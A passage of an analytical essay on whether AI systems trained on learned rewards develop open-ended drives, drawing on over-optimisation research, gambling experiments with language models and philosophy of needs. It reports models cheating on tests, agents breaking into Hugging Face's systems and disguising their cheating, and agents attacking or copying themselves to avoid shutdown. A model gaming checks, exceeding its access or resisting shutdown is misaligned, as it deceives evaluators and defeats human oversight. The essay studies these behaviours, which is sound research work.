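where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the policy's ordinary ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.) If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when d reached 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. By 60,000 answers it would be down to about 0.66, and by 24 million it would be gone. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it on up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the last d in the formula became log d.

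Random error in the proxy wouldn't normally produce such a fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread, each extra point on the proxy still adds half a point to the true score on average. For the true score to fall, the proxy has to be most wrong about the answers it scores highest. The reassurance example meets that condition if ten reassurances make the advice hard to find. If they add nothing, usefulness levels off.

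An imperfect proxy can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

Training a proxy on more comparisons increases the true gain it can produce, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true gain achievable with any amount of selection. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. If the peak were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The experiments used best-of-n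 and a mathematical reweighting of answers but did not train the policy, and the ratings came from a model.

Their theory also assumes that nobody chooses the pairs for comparison with the results in mind. A designer who suspects the counting rule can ask raters to compare two reassurances with three. A few hundred such comparisons would correct the rule, while a million more between zero, one and two would not. However, it is hard to know which rule to suspect.

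Other repairs give mixed results. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time, and a judge that reasons more before scoring isn't necessarily harder to fool. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports better results from audits, in which a stronger judge checks a random share of the answers and penalises bad ones. Frequent audits with mild penalties improved the answers, but rare audits with severe penalties barely helped, even though the average penalty was the same.

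None of these results shows that a policy wants anything. In best-of-n sampling, the policy never changes. A program picks the highest-scoring of n answers, yet the true score still rises and then falls as n grows. Over-optimisation therefore shows that a learned reward can keep rising after the goal it was meant to track has stopped improving, but it leaves open what happens to a policy trained on that reward.

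### From the signal to the policy

An argument that such a policy ends up with an open-ended drive could go like this:

1. Training favoured more of the proxy throughout the range that the policy met.
2. No case in training rewarded stopping.
3. The network generalises from its training by a simple rule.
4. So the policy pursues more of the proxy beyond that range too.

During training, the policy can produce a much wider range of answers than raters saw. If it writes an answer with four reassurances, a reward model that counts reassurances gives it a 4. Training then favours four reassurances over three, although no person ever compared them, so the policy is trained on the reward model's error.

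There is good evidence that policies do what raises their score, at least during training. Wang and colleagues edited reward models to give higher or lower scores for headings, list markers, summaries and lists of resources. Before each training run, they used the covariance formula to forecast how a small language model would change. Their forecasts for six starting policies agreed on 20 changes, and they predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. The forecasts also explained 82 per cent of the size of the changes.

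*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that policies learned to produce whatever the reward model scored highly but couldn't verify. With one reward model that was invented detail, and with another it was deflecting the question. Sycophancy, which the reward model neither detected nor rewarded, persisted without growing, though the researchers suspect it would grow under a reward model that rewarded agreement. So a bad habit can survive training even when training doesn't favour more and more of it.

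A policy may move less than expected even where the score keeps rising. When developers penalise drift from the starting model, theory predicts how far a given reward should eventually move the policy. Wang and colleagues found that their policies levelled off at about half that distance.

### Whether anything rewards stopping

Most language models get at least some training that rewards stopping. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learns from human text, in which letters, recipes and explanations all come to an end. Developers then usually train it on sample answers that end when they are complete.

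Many developers also subtract points for length, which rewards stopping, but where the policy stops depends on the shape of the score. Suppose the counting rule gives 1 point per reassurance and the length penalty takes away 0.5. Each further reassurance adds a net 0.5 points, so the highest-scoring answer has as many as will fit. If the penalty is 1.5, the highest-scoring answer has none, although two would have helped. When the score rises in a straight line like this, no constant penalty makes the policy stop at two. If the score is instead min(x, 2), where x is the number of reassurances, any penalty between 0 and 1 per reassurance makes two the highest-scoring number.

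Length penalties have had disappointing results. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a judge rated the policy's answers lower with a length penalty than with no safeguard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse. A penalty on one feature doesn't limit the others, so a policy could write short answers full of flattery.

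For tasks such as programming, developers often replace the reward model with a test that gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. This kind of reward has no equivalent of the counting rule, because an answer that passes earns nothing extra for being better.

With a pass/fail reward, any open-ended behavior comes from trying to secure the pass. An agent can rarely be certain beforehand that it will pass, so one whose only goal is to pass has a reason to keep checking its work for as long as checks take little effort. It also has a reason to find out how the test works, look for the expected answer, or interfere with the grading, since each of these can improve its chances.

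### How networks generalise

A policy's behaviour outside its training depends on which rule it learned, and several rules usually fit the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* offers some support for the idea that networks tend to learn simple ones. Models with less capacity, whether because they were smaller or because training let them change less, relied more on simple features such as length and extrapolated from them more strongly. A large model may therefore be less likely to learn that longer is always better.

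How simple a goal is for a network also depends on what the network has already learned. For a network that had learned only to count sentences, "more reassurance" would be a simpler goal than "enough reassurance for this person". A model trained on millions of human conversations has probably learned some concept of a person who has heard enough, so training could produce a goal based on that concept just as easily.

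An AI that knows more won't necessarily learn the rule its developers want, though. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler for an AI to learn than "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to keep track of what another person believes. The AI may even learn the second rule first, because in training it directly encounters the person's annoyance at catching a lie.

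### Reward and motive

A policy that writes too many reassurances may just have a habit of doing so, without pursuing any goal. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argues that the common forms of reinforcement learning don't generally produce systems that aim at reward. On his view, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. He imagines a developer who presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the processes active at those moments, which deal with rubbish and bins. If the AI later finds out about the button, it won't have been trained to reach for it.

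Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, just as evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim in life. Training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanied the reward. If the AI got a reward only when rubbish reached the bin, its training history fits wanting a tidy room as well as it fits wanting reward.

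Turner's argument mainly counts against the claim that a policy will seek its score. It counts much less against the four-step argument, in which the policy pursues reassurance or approval, because those are things in the world that accompanied the reward, and Turner would expect a trained system to pursue such things. A system could keep comforting people with no stopping point even if it did not seek its score.

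Turner's argument is also weaker for language models. The AI with the bins has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has read about reward, graders and benchmarks before reinforcement learning begins, so it could reason about its grader from the start, and training would strengthen that reasoning whenever it raised the score. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this when he first made the argument, and he thinks experiments should settle the question.

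Byrnes is more worried about systems that do come to match their reward, particularly a future kind of brain-like AI that keeps updating its desires as it operates. The more such an AI learns from its reward, the more closely its desires fit that reward, including the reward's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the AI might eventually force people to approve. Developers could stop the updating early, but then the AI's desires would depend on what it happened to learn first. They might also be based on vague ideas, such as "helpfulness", that change as the AI learns more about the world.

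Byrnes's scheme doesn't apply neatly to language models, and he says the line between desire and behaviour is blurry in the usual training of chatbots. He also thinks current language models behave reasonably mainly because they learned by imitating people, and he expects reinforcement learning to matter more in future. But the contrast between a close and a loose fit is useful for thinking about limits.

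A motive that closely fits the reward has the same limits as the reward. An assistant that aimed at the counting rule's score would keep trying to add reassurances, while one that aimed at a pass would have no reason to go beyond it. When the fit is loose, the reward's limits don't determine the motive's. If training ended when most answers had two or three reassurances, the policy might have learned to write two or three and stop, even though the reward model would have given ten a higher score. Or it might have learned to comfort anxious people, and to keep doing so even when someone needs to be told to go to hospital.

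### Cheating for a pass

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a report on testing OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating on software tasks (METR, 2026). It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

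The cheating made it nearly impossible to measure the model's ability. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures reliable. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

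These are clear cases of a model getting credit without doing the work in the intended way. They fit score-seeking, but they also fit a model that learned in training to get past obstacles by any route, without aiming at scores. METR adds that the wording of the task and the surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which counts somewhat against a fixed appetite for scores. A test could distinguish the explanations by offering a model a choice between completing a task with no credit and getting credit for an incomplete task. Turner counts a system as aiming at reward only if it reliably takes the credit.

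Nothing in METR's account shows that the model tried to get more than a pass. An open-ended drive for scores should continue after the model has secured a pass. The model might, for example, look for ways to score 110 out of 100 or to pass tests that nobody had set it. Cheating that stops once the model has passed is compatible with a motive that a pass fully satisfies.

A month later, a large group of OpenAI's agents went much further. While working on computer-security exercises that an automatic scorer would grade, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a six-day inquiry they carried out at OpenAI on behalf of METR. The company gave them about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including the agents' written reasoning.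 Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings under the same title.

About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They broke in mostly to try to pass a test. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources they could share.

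The agents had a general method of cheating within a few hours of their first message. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by obvious cheating. A reward of at most 1 was enough to drive this enormous effort because the agents never felt sure of getting it. From the outside, that can look the same as a drive with no limit.

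Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as each agent seeking its own score. A few deliberately ended their attempts early to give the others information about the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks. Perhaps some thought they were already disqualified and had little to lose. The agents may also have been copying how people behave in teams, or have adopted the group's success as a goal. Their written reasoning helps but doesn't settle the question, because a model's stated reason may differ from what produced the action.

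### Language models at the slot machine

Gambling experiments come closer to testing whether a model recognises when it has enough. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each to play a slot machine. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake, so a player lost 10 cents on average for every dollar bet and did best by not playing. The models could stop at any time. "Addiction" in the title refers only to patterns of betting and does not imply that a model craves anything.

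When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the rate was between 5 and 72 per cent, depending on the model. Lee and colleagues then gave one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets it at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks it once, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
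| The model picks again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model picks again every round, up to $100 | 80% |

The model played about 16 rounds when it could change its stake after a loss, but usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed. Part of this difference may be because a player who loses $70 out of $100 can't afford another $70 bet, but can still make a smaller one if the rules allow it.

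A second experiment looked at goals. In each round, the models could leave safely or choose one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. When the prompt asked them to set their own target, the models went bankrupt in about 36 per cent of games, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. They also raised their target during play in nearly half the games with this prompt, compared with 11 to 17 per cent without it. When Lee and colleagues counted only targets that a model had stated outright, the share was 25 to 37 per cent with the prompt and about zero without it.

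In about half the games, the models kept to their targets. Where a target rose during play, the behavior looks much like an open-ended drive, because a gambler who wants $150, gets close and then decides on $200 never has enough. But the target may have risen only once, which would make the desire larger without making it unlimited.

The models in these games also seem to have been bad at pursuing money, rather than insatiable for it. Every gamble lost money on average, so a model that wanted as much money as possible should have left at once. In the second experiment, telling a model to maximise its reward did not change how often it went bankrupt, while asking it to set itself a target nearly doubled the rate. On the slot machine, an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that had such a gap.

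Score-seeking doesn't explain the results well either. Lee and colleagues tested the models as released and gave them no reward for winning. Any link with earlier training would have to be indirect, perhaps through a general habit of carrying on with a task.

Imitation is a more natural explanation, because human writing is full of gamblers who chase their losses and raise their targets. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding a sample game to the prompt, in which a player kept increasing the stakes. This raised bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule, and they concluded that imitation explains little of the effect. But the test only covers copying from the prompt. One more example might not change the behavior of a model that had already absorbed the pattern from millions of pages of training text.

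In two of the models, Lee and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity in rounds with unusually bold bets to its activity in rounds with unusually cautious ones. Adding this difference to the network's activity during play made both models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet less. In one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, a pattern from one game often changed how much the model bet in another. Seven of ten such tests came out as predicted, one short of the pass mark they had set in advance. This is modest evidence of a disposition that carries over between games, as a drive would, though it concerns how boldly the model bets and not how much money would satisfy it.

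Researchers could look for the source of the rising targets by running the same games on each model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the models picked up the habit from human writing, the earlier versions should raise their targets about as often. If they don't raise them, reinforcement learning would be the likelier source. Researchers could then test directly for a limit by giving the trained model an explicit target, setting up the game so that overshooting has almost no downside, and checking whether the model stops at the target.

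## What bodies supply that trained systems lack

The language models that played the slot machine had no needs that money could meet, such as food or rent. Some people conclude that a machine without needs can't want anything, while others think it can want things but has nothing to make it stop.

### Two arguments from the same absence

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Robot says: Whatever* (2018), compared AI systems to a character in a Henry James novella to whom nobody has ever really mattered. Nothing matters to AI systems either, she wrote. Her reasoning, which a blog post, Decoherency's *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), quotes at length, comes to this:

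1. What matters to people depends ultimately on their needs, from food and safety to love and respect.
2. Only living organisms have needs.
3. AI systems are not living organisms.
4. So nothing matters to an AI system.

Margaret Boden concluded that robots wouldn't take over society, because "they certainly won't want to", according to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

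The opposite argument starts from the same lack of needs:

1. An animal stops pursuing a good when it has met its need for that good.
2. A trained system has no needs.
3. Nothing else would make it stop.
4. So whatever it pursues, it pursues without limit.

Tomasik (2014) comes close to this when he warns that a simple reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may keep exploiting one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. But a designer could give a machine both boredom and diminishing returns without giving it any needs, so his version leaves the third step open.

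Both arguments assume that motives come from needs. Boden concludes that a system without needs has no motives. The opposite argument is that the system does have motives, and that they are like an animal's but without the part that regulates them.

A wish to see a particular film is a problem for both, because it doesn't come from a need and ends after one viewing. Boden could reply that a taste for films ultimately grows out of human needs, since people take many of their goals from their culture. But a language model has also taken a great deal from human culture, so she would need another reason to exclude the model.

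In one of Boden's examples, a man queues for rye bread. He may be hungry, but he may also want to paint a still life, test the bread for ergot or eat 50 loaves to set a record. His purpose determines how many loaves are enough. A painter needs only one, while a record-breaker keeps eating long after he is full and stops at 50. Hunger sets the limit only if the man is buying the bread because he is hungry.

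### Steering without caring

Even if Boden is right that nothing matters to a computer, her reassurance doesn't follow. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a reply to her lecture, points out that machines could do dangerous things without caring about them. For instance, a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road.

Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, would go further and say that such a car can care. One reader of the post argued that a robot vacuum cleaner looking for a socket when its battery runs low is exactly analogous to a hungry person. Another objected that the robot is only a clever arrangement of switches, with no more desire than a thermostat.

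A third reader offered a definition that excludes the thermostat. Under it, a system cares about its goals if it represents them, compares them with the results it expects from each action, is drawn to the actions that fulfil them better, and weighs its goals against one another. A digger wasp fails the last condition. It drags its prey to the nest and goes in to inspect, and whenever an experimenter moves the prey a few inches, it repeats the whole routine while its young go unfed.

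An assistant that changes its methods from one user to the next to get higher approval could meet this definition. Whether to call this "care" is partly a question about words. To predict what the assistant will do, we only need to know that the disposition steers its behaviour, which it can do without any need or feeling behind it. But the definition sets no limit on how much a system seeks, so a system could care in this sense about getting one loaf of bread or all the bread in the world.

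### How the missing body changes things

An animal constantly uses energy, so it needs food again within hours of a meal. A factual question, such as how many grams are in an ounce, doesn't need to be answered again the next day. Without a need that keeps returning, a machine is less likely to pursue something endlessly. But because hunger returns, an animal encounters food thousands of times, both hungry and full, and can learn that food is worth less to it when it is full. A system that never had enough of anything during training has had no chance to learn this.

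Satiety and fatigue both stop an animal, though only satiety means that it has had enough. A network doesn't tire, and someone else pays for its electricity. A forum post, *Does Robust Agency Require a Self*, argues that an agent decides how much to think by weighing what it loses by thinking against what it gains. A system that loses nothing by continuing has no such reason to stop when the benefits become tiny. It may carry on much longer, like the person with logarithmic wants who starts hoarding when the thing becomes easy to get. Lacking fatigue doesn't make a drive open-ended, but it removes much of what would otherwise limit such a drive. Developers can restore some of these limits by penalizing the system for each step or giving it a fixed budget.

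An animal that dies loses every future meal and all its future offspring, so evolution favoured animals that avoid death. Switching off a language model destroys nothing if someone keeps its weights, which makes a drive to survive less likely. But mortality also limits how much an animal can use. Ignoring interest and inflation, a person who expects to live 40 more years and spends £20,000 a year has enough at £800,000, while no sum is enough for a system that spends money and plans without an end date.

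Animals receive rewards throughout their lives, while most language models receive none after training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) adds that this training happens offline and includes no explicit mechanism for feedback about the model's own internal workings. A released model therefore can't develop a new appetite through reward, as a person can by taking up gambling. It can't lose one that way either, because if training left it with an outdated value for something, repeated worthless results wouldn't change its weights.

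Training also usually comes in episodes. Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that a system won't care about preserving itself if its episodes offer no long-term rewards, because it would gain nothing by surviving. This is a good reason to doubt that training on single answers produces a drive to survive, but the argument is weaker for agents that train on tasks lasting many hours, since an agent that shuts down halfway loses the reward for finishing.

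Gwern's main argument is that robots can copy skills that animals have to learn for themselves. A kitten plays because it has to learn to hunt, and nobody can transfer an adult cat's skills into its brain. The makers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body, and each robot would need only seconds or minutes to adjust to its own legs. Gwern thinks curiosity is often unnecessary for the same reason. A large group of robots that pool their experience can explore with each one acting on a different guess about the world until it succeeds or fails.

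The simulated bird that did best with a permanent exploration bonus fits this account, because it had a poor memory and no other birds to learn from. If Gwern is right, designers have less reason to build restless drives into systems that can share skills. But copying also removes a reason for caution. An animal that stakes everything on one guess risks its life, while a group of robots that share skills risks only one robot. Gwern compares robots that gamble this way to fanatics. His argument is about what a system needs to do well, and a language model might have picked up restlessness it doesn't need from the writing of restless people.

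### Human wants without human stomachs

Human writing describes hunger, greed and ambition in detail, but it may not convey well how they feel in the body. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) suggests that a model can learn much about the shared structure of human experience from language, yet have difficulty learning bodily sensations. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) write that models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need".

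A model trained on human writing might copy a want without the feeling that ends it in people. But that writing also contains evidence of limits, such as characters who push their plates away and recipes that list how many people they serve. A model could learn the limit on eating as part of the usual pattern of a meal, even though it never gets full. It would probably learn less about limits from writing about money and fame, because people so often describe never having enough of either.

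Experiments suggest that how a language model agent acts when its survival is at stake depends heavily on how the prompt describes the situation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct* (2025), pairs of agents in a simulated world were running out of energy and could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Some other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked in these trials. An agent that depended on the energy would need it just as much under either description, so the drop suggests that GPT-4o was partly following a familiar story. The percentages match five attacks in six trials and one in six, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

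*Survive at All Costs* (2026) told agents that they would lose their jobs if the company kept making losses. Some models took risky actions that they avoided under normal conditions, and the researchers linked this to a human-like self-preservation trait in the models. Human writing describes many employees who break rules to keep their jobs. A model that had learned this pattern could behave the same way without having anything to lose, and its actions would be just as risky for the company.

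### Giving a machine something to lose

Some researchers agree with Boden that today's machines care about nothing, but think engineers could change that. In *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, Ball reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose giving machines a similar stake. They say an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, which is to preserve itself.

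If people keep a robot's wires connected and its temperature comfortable, it has no use for feelings that warn of danger. Man and Damasio would therefore build robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the "skin" would threaten the parts underneath and the robot would have to respond. They expect such a robot to discover its own goals and cope better with surprises. To keep people safe around it, they suggest two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy" (Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*).

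Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried part of this idea in software. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some of which could also change its learning rate. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network tested a copy of itself on recent examples, with and without a digit's effect, and kept whichever rate gave better accuracy.

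The researchers then kept swapping labels, so that images of zeros, for example, counted as nines. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to that of guessing, while the "needful" network kept improving. Man and colleagues tested only two simple image sets and did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically.

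It is doubtful that this network has a need. In the published pseudocode, the change to the learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, and the algorithm makes the change only after checking that it helps. Mistaking a 9 for a 0 therefore does the network no direct harm. It only leads the algorithm to test a lower rate when it might have tested a higher one.

The network has no set point either. It accepts whatever makes it more accurate, and after a period with many swaps it tended to keep its high learning rate even when swaps became less frequent. Man and colleagues say that the object is "simply to keep playing the game". That goal gives a machine a reason to act, but it has no point at which the machine has survived long enough. A survival goal could therefore be as open-ended as a trader's wish for more money, even if the machine needs only a limited amount of each thing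 to survive.

Kadambi and colleagues, who include Damasio, want to extend the idea to language models. They cite experiments in which artificial agents helped one another only when their internal states were linked, so that one agent's shortage counted as a shortage for the other. They hope that a similar link with people would make AI systems safer. However, a language model can't sense a user's distress directly and would have to estimate it from what the user writes. That estimate would be another learned proxy, which could go wrong as approval scores do.

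### A thermodynamic account

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that trained systems lack something more basic than a vulnerable body. In a brain, he says, small random fluctuations in the cells help shape what the whole animal believes and does. A digital computer works only because its circuits suppress such fluctuations, so that every bit is exactly 0 or 1. He compares its programs to a sign made of burning letters, whose message depends on the shape of the letters and would be the same with any other source of light.

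Kiefer holds that real desire requires "mortal" computation, in which the thinking can't be separated from the physical stuff and dies with it. A living thing, on his account, minimises a quantity called free energy. In a simple version, with q for the probability of each option and E for its cost, this is

$$F = \sum_i q_i E_i + \sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

The first sum is the average cost. The second is the negative of the entropy of the agent's choices, so it gets smaller as they become more varied. If two options cost 0 and 1, an agent that minimised only cost would always choose the first. An agent that minimised F would choose the first about 73 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent. The agent's motivation therefore includes a pull towards variety from the start, and Kiefer thinks this pull explains curiosity and the ability to outgrow old goals.

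An artificial agent that only maximises a reward has no such pull. Kiefer argues that it has no reason to pass up a way to cheat, such as switching off a camera so that it sees no mess to clean. He expects cheating to increase as agents become more capable. People sometimes cheat their own reward systems with drugs, but he regards such cheating as a disorder in people and as normal behaviour for a pure reward maximiser.

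The argument assumes that the agent aims at its reward, which Turner disputes for trained systems. Even if the agent does, the argument doesn't show that digital hardware causes reward hacking. Olds's rats had living bodies with fluctuating cells, and some still pressed the lever thousands of times an hour. The models that METR caught cheating less often than GPT-5.6 Sol also run on digital hardware, so something else must explain the difference.

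Software can also calculate F. Many developers also penalize a policy for drifting from the starting model, which has a related effect because it discourages the policy from putting all its probability on one answer. Kiefer replies that the formula isn't enough and that the effect has to come from the physics itself. But he doesn't show why physical noise would prevent cheating if the same amount of calculated noise would not. One could test this by running the same agent with random numbers from a program and then from a physical source. Kiefer treats that switch as only a first step towards mortal computation, so finding no difference wouldn't refute him.

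Kiefer's account combines parts of both arguments about needs. Like Boden, he thinks digital systems have no real motives, and he thinks this makes them less likely to become successful schemers. But he also expects them to pursue their reward in any way they can find. If they do, their lack of real motives doesn't make them much safer. OpenAI's agents spent days disguising their cheating on the Hugging Face exercises, and the damage didn't depend on whether they wanted anything in Kiefer's sense.

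### Whether power and continued operation are needs

An AI system needs electricity and computing power in the sense that it can't run without them. Decoherency argues against Boden that anything that propagates needs something like food and safety in this sense, even if it doesn't want them. But an arsonist needs a match in the same sense, and going without one doesn't harm him. Electricity would be a need in a stronger sense only if the system were harmed by lacking it.

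A plant sickens and dies without light, but a language model without electricity remains stored as a file and is unchanged when a developer restores the power a year later. The interruption harms anyone who was relying on the model's work, but it harms the model only if running is good for it, which nobody has established. If running were good for it, the model would need power whether or not it wanted any.

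A system might also treat its own operation as a means to its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to preserve themselves, but Boden complained that he simply assumed they could care about doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has an argument that avoids this objection because it doesn't require an agent to have feelings about survival. Asked in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) about his remark that chatbots "want to survive like we do", he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it has to survive to reach its goals.

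If survival is a subgoal, though, the main goal limits it, just as a doctor gives only as much medicine as health requires. In the test behind Hinton's remark, researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company was shutting it down because of that goal and describing how it might copy itself to another server. A chatbot with that instruction has a reason to keep running as long as the world could have more renewable energy, while one that has to write a single report has no reason to keep running once the report is done. So the test is poor evidence that chatbots want to survive as people do, since people usually want to go on living after they finish a piece of work.

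Some developers now deliberately make survival the goal. Bankless, an outlet that covers cryptocurrency, describes the Automaton, an agent that has to earn the money for its own computing. It spends less when its balance is low, and according to Conway, the project behind it, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agent's instructions and circumstances can make the underlying language model act as if it wants to survive, but the shutdown rule doesn't give the model that desire, because the program would stop when the money ran out whether or not the model had it.

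*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) illustrates such a system with an agent that earns $5 for work such as designing a poster, pays $0.75 in running costs and uses its income to make copies of itself. If the $0.75 were a daily cost, an agent told to run for 30 days would need only $22.50, while one told to run for as long as possible could always use more.

Copying is another route to a survival drive. Agents that earn more than they spend could multiply, and the rest would stop running, so habits that keep an agent running would become more common even if nobody had trained for them. A forum post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate*, describes this process but presents its scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions.

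For such agents, the daily bill keeps renewing a shortage, as metabolism does for an animal. Whether an agent can reach anything like fullness depends on what it stores. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a machine that sends reserve power to its main battery whenever the charge falls below a certain level. That battery can fill up, whereas the Automaton's bank balance can be too low but never too high.

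## Whether one open-ended drive makes a whole agent insatiable

A machine that wants a full battery and as much money as possible will still want more money once its battery is full. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the same is true of any mixture of desires that includes an open-ended one. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but stops worrying about oxygen once there is enough. The same person may also want to make the world better, and would keep doing so for a long time if it were easy and cheap. Because this second desire has no limit, the person's desires as a whole have no limit either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many complicated goals. They argue that even if one nuclear power plant could supply the energy for nearly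 all of them, a single unsatisfied goal would make the AI prefer to spend the rest of the universe's resources on that goal.

Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An advanced AI will have many different goals.
2. At least one of them will have no attainable point of enough.
3. The AI can pursue that goal further without giving up any of the others.
4. So it will always prefer to have more.

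Having more goals does make the second step more likely. If each goal had a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, independently of the rest, an AI with 20 goals would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one open-ended goal. With 100 goals, the chance would be over 99 per cent. But goals that come from the same training probably aren't independent. For example, training that reliably rewarded stopping might give all of them a limit.

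Yudkowsky and Soares don't state the third step, and it can fail. Suppose a collector always wants more paintings but cares more about not stealing. She would love to own everything in the museum, but she doesn't take any of it. Her desire for paintings is open-ended, yet it affects what she does only when she can get them honestly.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an AI could have a similar aversion to seeking power. It says this possibility probably doesn't change much if we know nothing about the AI's preferences, presumably because an unknown AI could just as easily like power for its own sake.

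### What the agent would risk for more

The argument's conclusion is about what an agent prefers. What it does also depends on what it would have to risk. Suppose an agent has one satiable want, worth 100 when met, and also values every unit of some resource at 0.01:

$$V = 100\,s + 0.01\,x$$

Here s is 1 if the satiable want is met and 0 if it isn't, and x is the number of units. The agent already has the 100 but no units, and it can gamble. If it wins, it keeps the 100 and gets N units. If it loses, it has nothing. An agent that maximises average value gambles when its chance of success, p, is high enough:

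$$p > \frac{100}{100 + 0.01N}$$

For 1,000 units, the agent gambles only if its chance of success is above about 91 per cent. For 1,000,000 units, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough. The same desires therefore make it very cautious in the first case and reckless in the second.

Even a very weak drive can do harm, because the weight of the drive and the size of the prize appear in the formula only as a product, so a larger prize can always make up for a smaller weight. If each unit were worth a thousand times less, the agent would again need a 91 per cent chance of winning to gamble for a million units, but only a 1 per cent chance to gamble for a billion. In practice, the size of the prize is likely to matter more, since the weight may stay the same after training while the prizes within the agent's reach grow with its abilities.

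A large enough gain can also outweigh an aversion. If the agent loses 50 in value by stealing, it won't steal 1,000 units even when success is certain, but it will steal 10,000. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) proves that an "aligned" agent never confronts people, however likely they are to switch it off. The proof works because resisting would lower that agent's utility by more than it could gain.

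### Ceilings and aversion to risk

The result changes a great deal if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The three agents below all start by valuing a unit at about 0.01, and all have 100 to lose. The table gives the chance of success each one would demand before gambling:

| Value of x units | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 1 million | Prize of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01x | 91% | 1% | 0.000001% |
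| 10 ln(1 + x/1,000) | 94% | 59% | 33% |
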